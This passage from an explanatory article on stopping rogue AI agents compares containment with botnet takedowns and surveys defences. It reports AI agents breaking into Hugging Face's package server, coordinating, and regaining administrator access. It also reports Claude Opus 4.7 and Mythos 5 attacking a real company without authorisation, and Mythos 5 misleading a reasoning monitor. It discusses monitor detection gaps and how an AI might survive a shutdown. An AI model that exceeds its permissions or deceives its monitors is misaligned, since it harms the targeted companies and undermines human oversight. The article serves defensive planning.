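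Defenders would also have to clean up what the copies leave behind. OpenAI reports that on July 19, after the original agents had been stopped, agents running a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. These agents had not taken part in the first break-in.

Finding every case can be difficult even in a company's own records, and nobody has comparable records for the whole internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the incident from January 2026 because the search left out some relevant transcripts. It later widened the search to about 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

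A complete takedown is much easier while every copy runs on one company's computers. The Hugging Face attack slowed sharply after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together, and they think the attack also lost momentum because it had produced little that helped the agents with their tests. But no operator elsewhere could restart the agents the way TrickBot's operators had brought back their servers.

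### Copies that need no orders

Bots usually become much less useful when defenders cut their command channel, because they wait for instructions. A copy of an AI may already have a goal and be able to plan its next steps. If so, cutting its contact with other copies would isolate it but might not stop it. Whether a command channel is available would then be a poor measure of how much harm the AI could do, and defenders would have to count running copies instead.

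The OpenAI agents started with separate tasks and no common commander, but coordinators emerged among them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 20% of the assignments on the main channel on July 9 but about 5% by July 11, as others became more active. Removing that agent would probably have disrupted some projects without ending the group's cooperation.

Cutting the channel would still have been worthwhile. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents shared discoveries and tools, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own test to collect information for the rest. They also duplicated work and had conflicts. An isolated agent could have continued, but without the benefit of what the others had learned.

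There might also be nobody to arrest, whereas police had someone to arrest in the Kelihos case. A criminal whom police can find might have released the rogue AI, but it could also come from an accident at a company. The developer would then have strong reasons to help. Unlike botnet operators, OpenAI and Anthropic both shut down or investigated their own models, searched their records and gave outsiders access to some of them.

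Unlike ordinary malware, an AI may also respond to information. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted this. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Defenders could not rely on such clues, however, because Mythos 5 continued despite much stronger hints. An AI might also have good reason to distrust a message from whoever was trying to stop it.

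### Can anyone stop an AI that has already spread?

Optimists think defenders can catch an AI early or protect the systems it would attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and believes none of those incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Both companies tested their monitors on attacks they already understood, so the results may not apply to unfamiliar ones.

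A RAND paper proposes practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a sceptical reply, points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would protect people from an AI that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state as well as from one that obeyed nobody.

Others trust technical controls less. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitoring can also fail. In one Anthropic test, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's claims about a simulation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes another Anthropic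 test, in which monitoring had ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It detected eight attacks every time and never detected 20 others.

Vermeer considers what the United States could do if these defences failed and a rogue AI had already spread around the world, or was about to. He assumes the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. He examines three emergency measures the country might be able to take quickly and alone, and finds none of them reliable.

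The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and the walls of data centres might protect the computers inside. The pulses could also do enormous damage to power grids that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

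Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, including the domain name system (DNS), which most botnets have relied on. Twelve organisations operate the DNS root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the servers' records had expired. But an AI could store the addresses it needed and connect without looking up names. Disconnecting the physical network would be harder still, because it has more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links.

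When a registry suspends a botnet's domain, almost nobody else notices. Shutting down the whole DNS would affect everyone, and might inconvenience people more than the AI. According to Vermeer, even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without using the internet to coordinate.

The third measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this might be more effective than the other two, but notes that nobody has built such a program. A program able to defeat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But defenders could give their program entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computers wherever it could.

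Botnet history supports some of the optimism about stopping an AI that still depends on a few companies. If those companies act together, they can probably stop it without harming many other people. The same history gives little reason to expect an easy solution once the AI has spread widely, which is the situation Vermeer is pessimistic about. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says these would probably work better if authorities knew where the AI was running.

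### What defenders could prepare

Defenders of the DNS learned to arrange help before they needed it. ICANN had weeks to persuade the registries to help against Conficker, but an AI that recovered within hours would leave no time for that. Cloud companies, AI developers, payment firms and police would need to know in advance whom to call and what evidence each of them would accept.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much direct contact between companies can help. By July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because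 of the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

Customer checks could make it harder for an AI to obtain new computers after it lost the old ones. A cloud company could verify who is behind a large order and, when it closes an account, look for others linked to it, much as the GNSO has proposed for registrars and domain names. But neither measure would help much if another company accepted the same customer without checking, so providers would need to share warnings.

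Providers also need a way to revoke access quickly. Axios reports that MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the agent's credentials. This should help with agents that need those credentials, but it would not stop a copy running on a computer outside the customer's control. OpenAI is building tools to stop tests across the company by agent, task or type of work, and is working on a way to end them automatically if staff do not answer an alert.

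Specialised chips could be a shared dependency that defenders can target and that an AI would find much harder to replace. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Cancelling the licence would make the chip useless to a rogue AI, even one that had a copy of its own weights. Axios notes that existing versions would need better protection against tampering. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to cooperate to ensure that all such chips included the licensing feature. Older chips without it would presumably remain in use for years.

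Joint exercises could show whether any of these arrangements work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one for emergency planners as well as AI companies. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries.

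An exercise for cloud companies and AI developers could be more practical. The organisers could open harmless test accounts at several providers, report them all at once and time how long each provider took to close them. They could then try to open replacements. This would give defenders their first estimates of the working and recovery times needed for the availability calculation.
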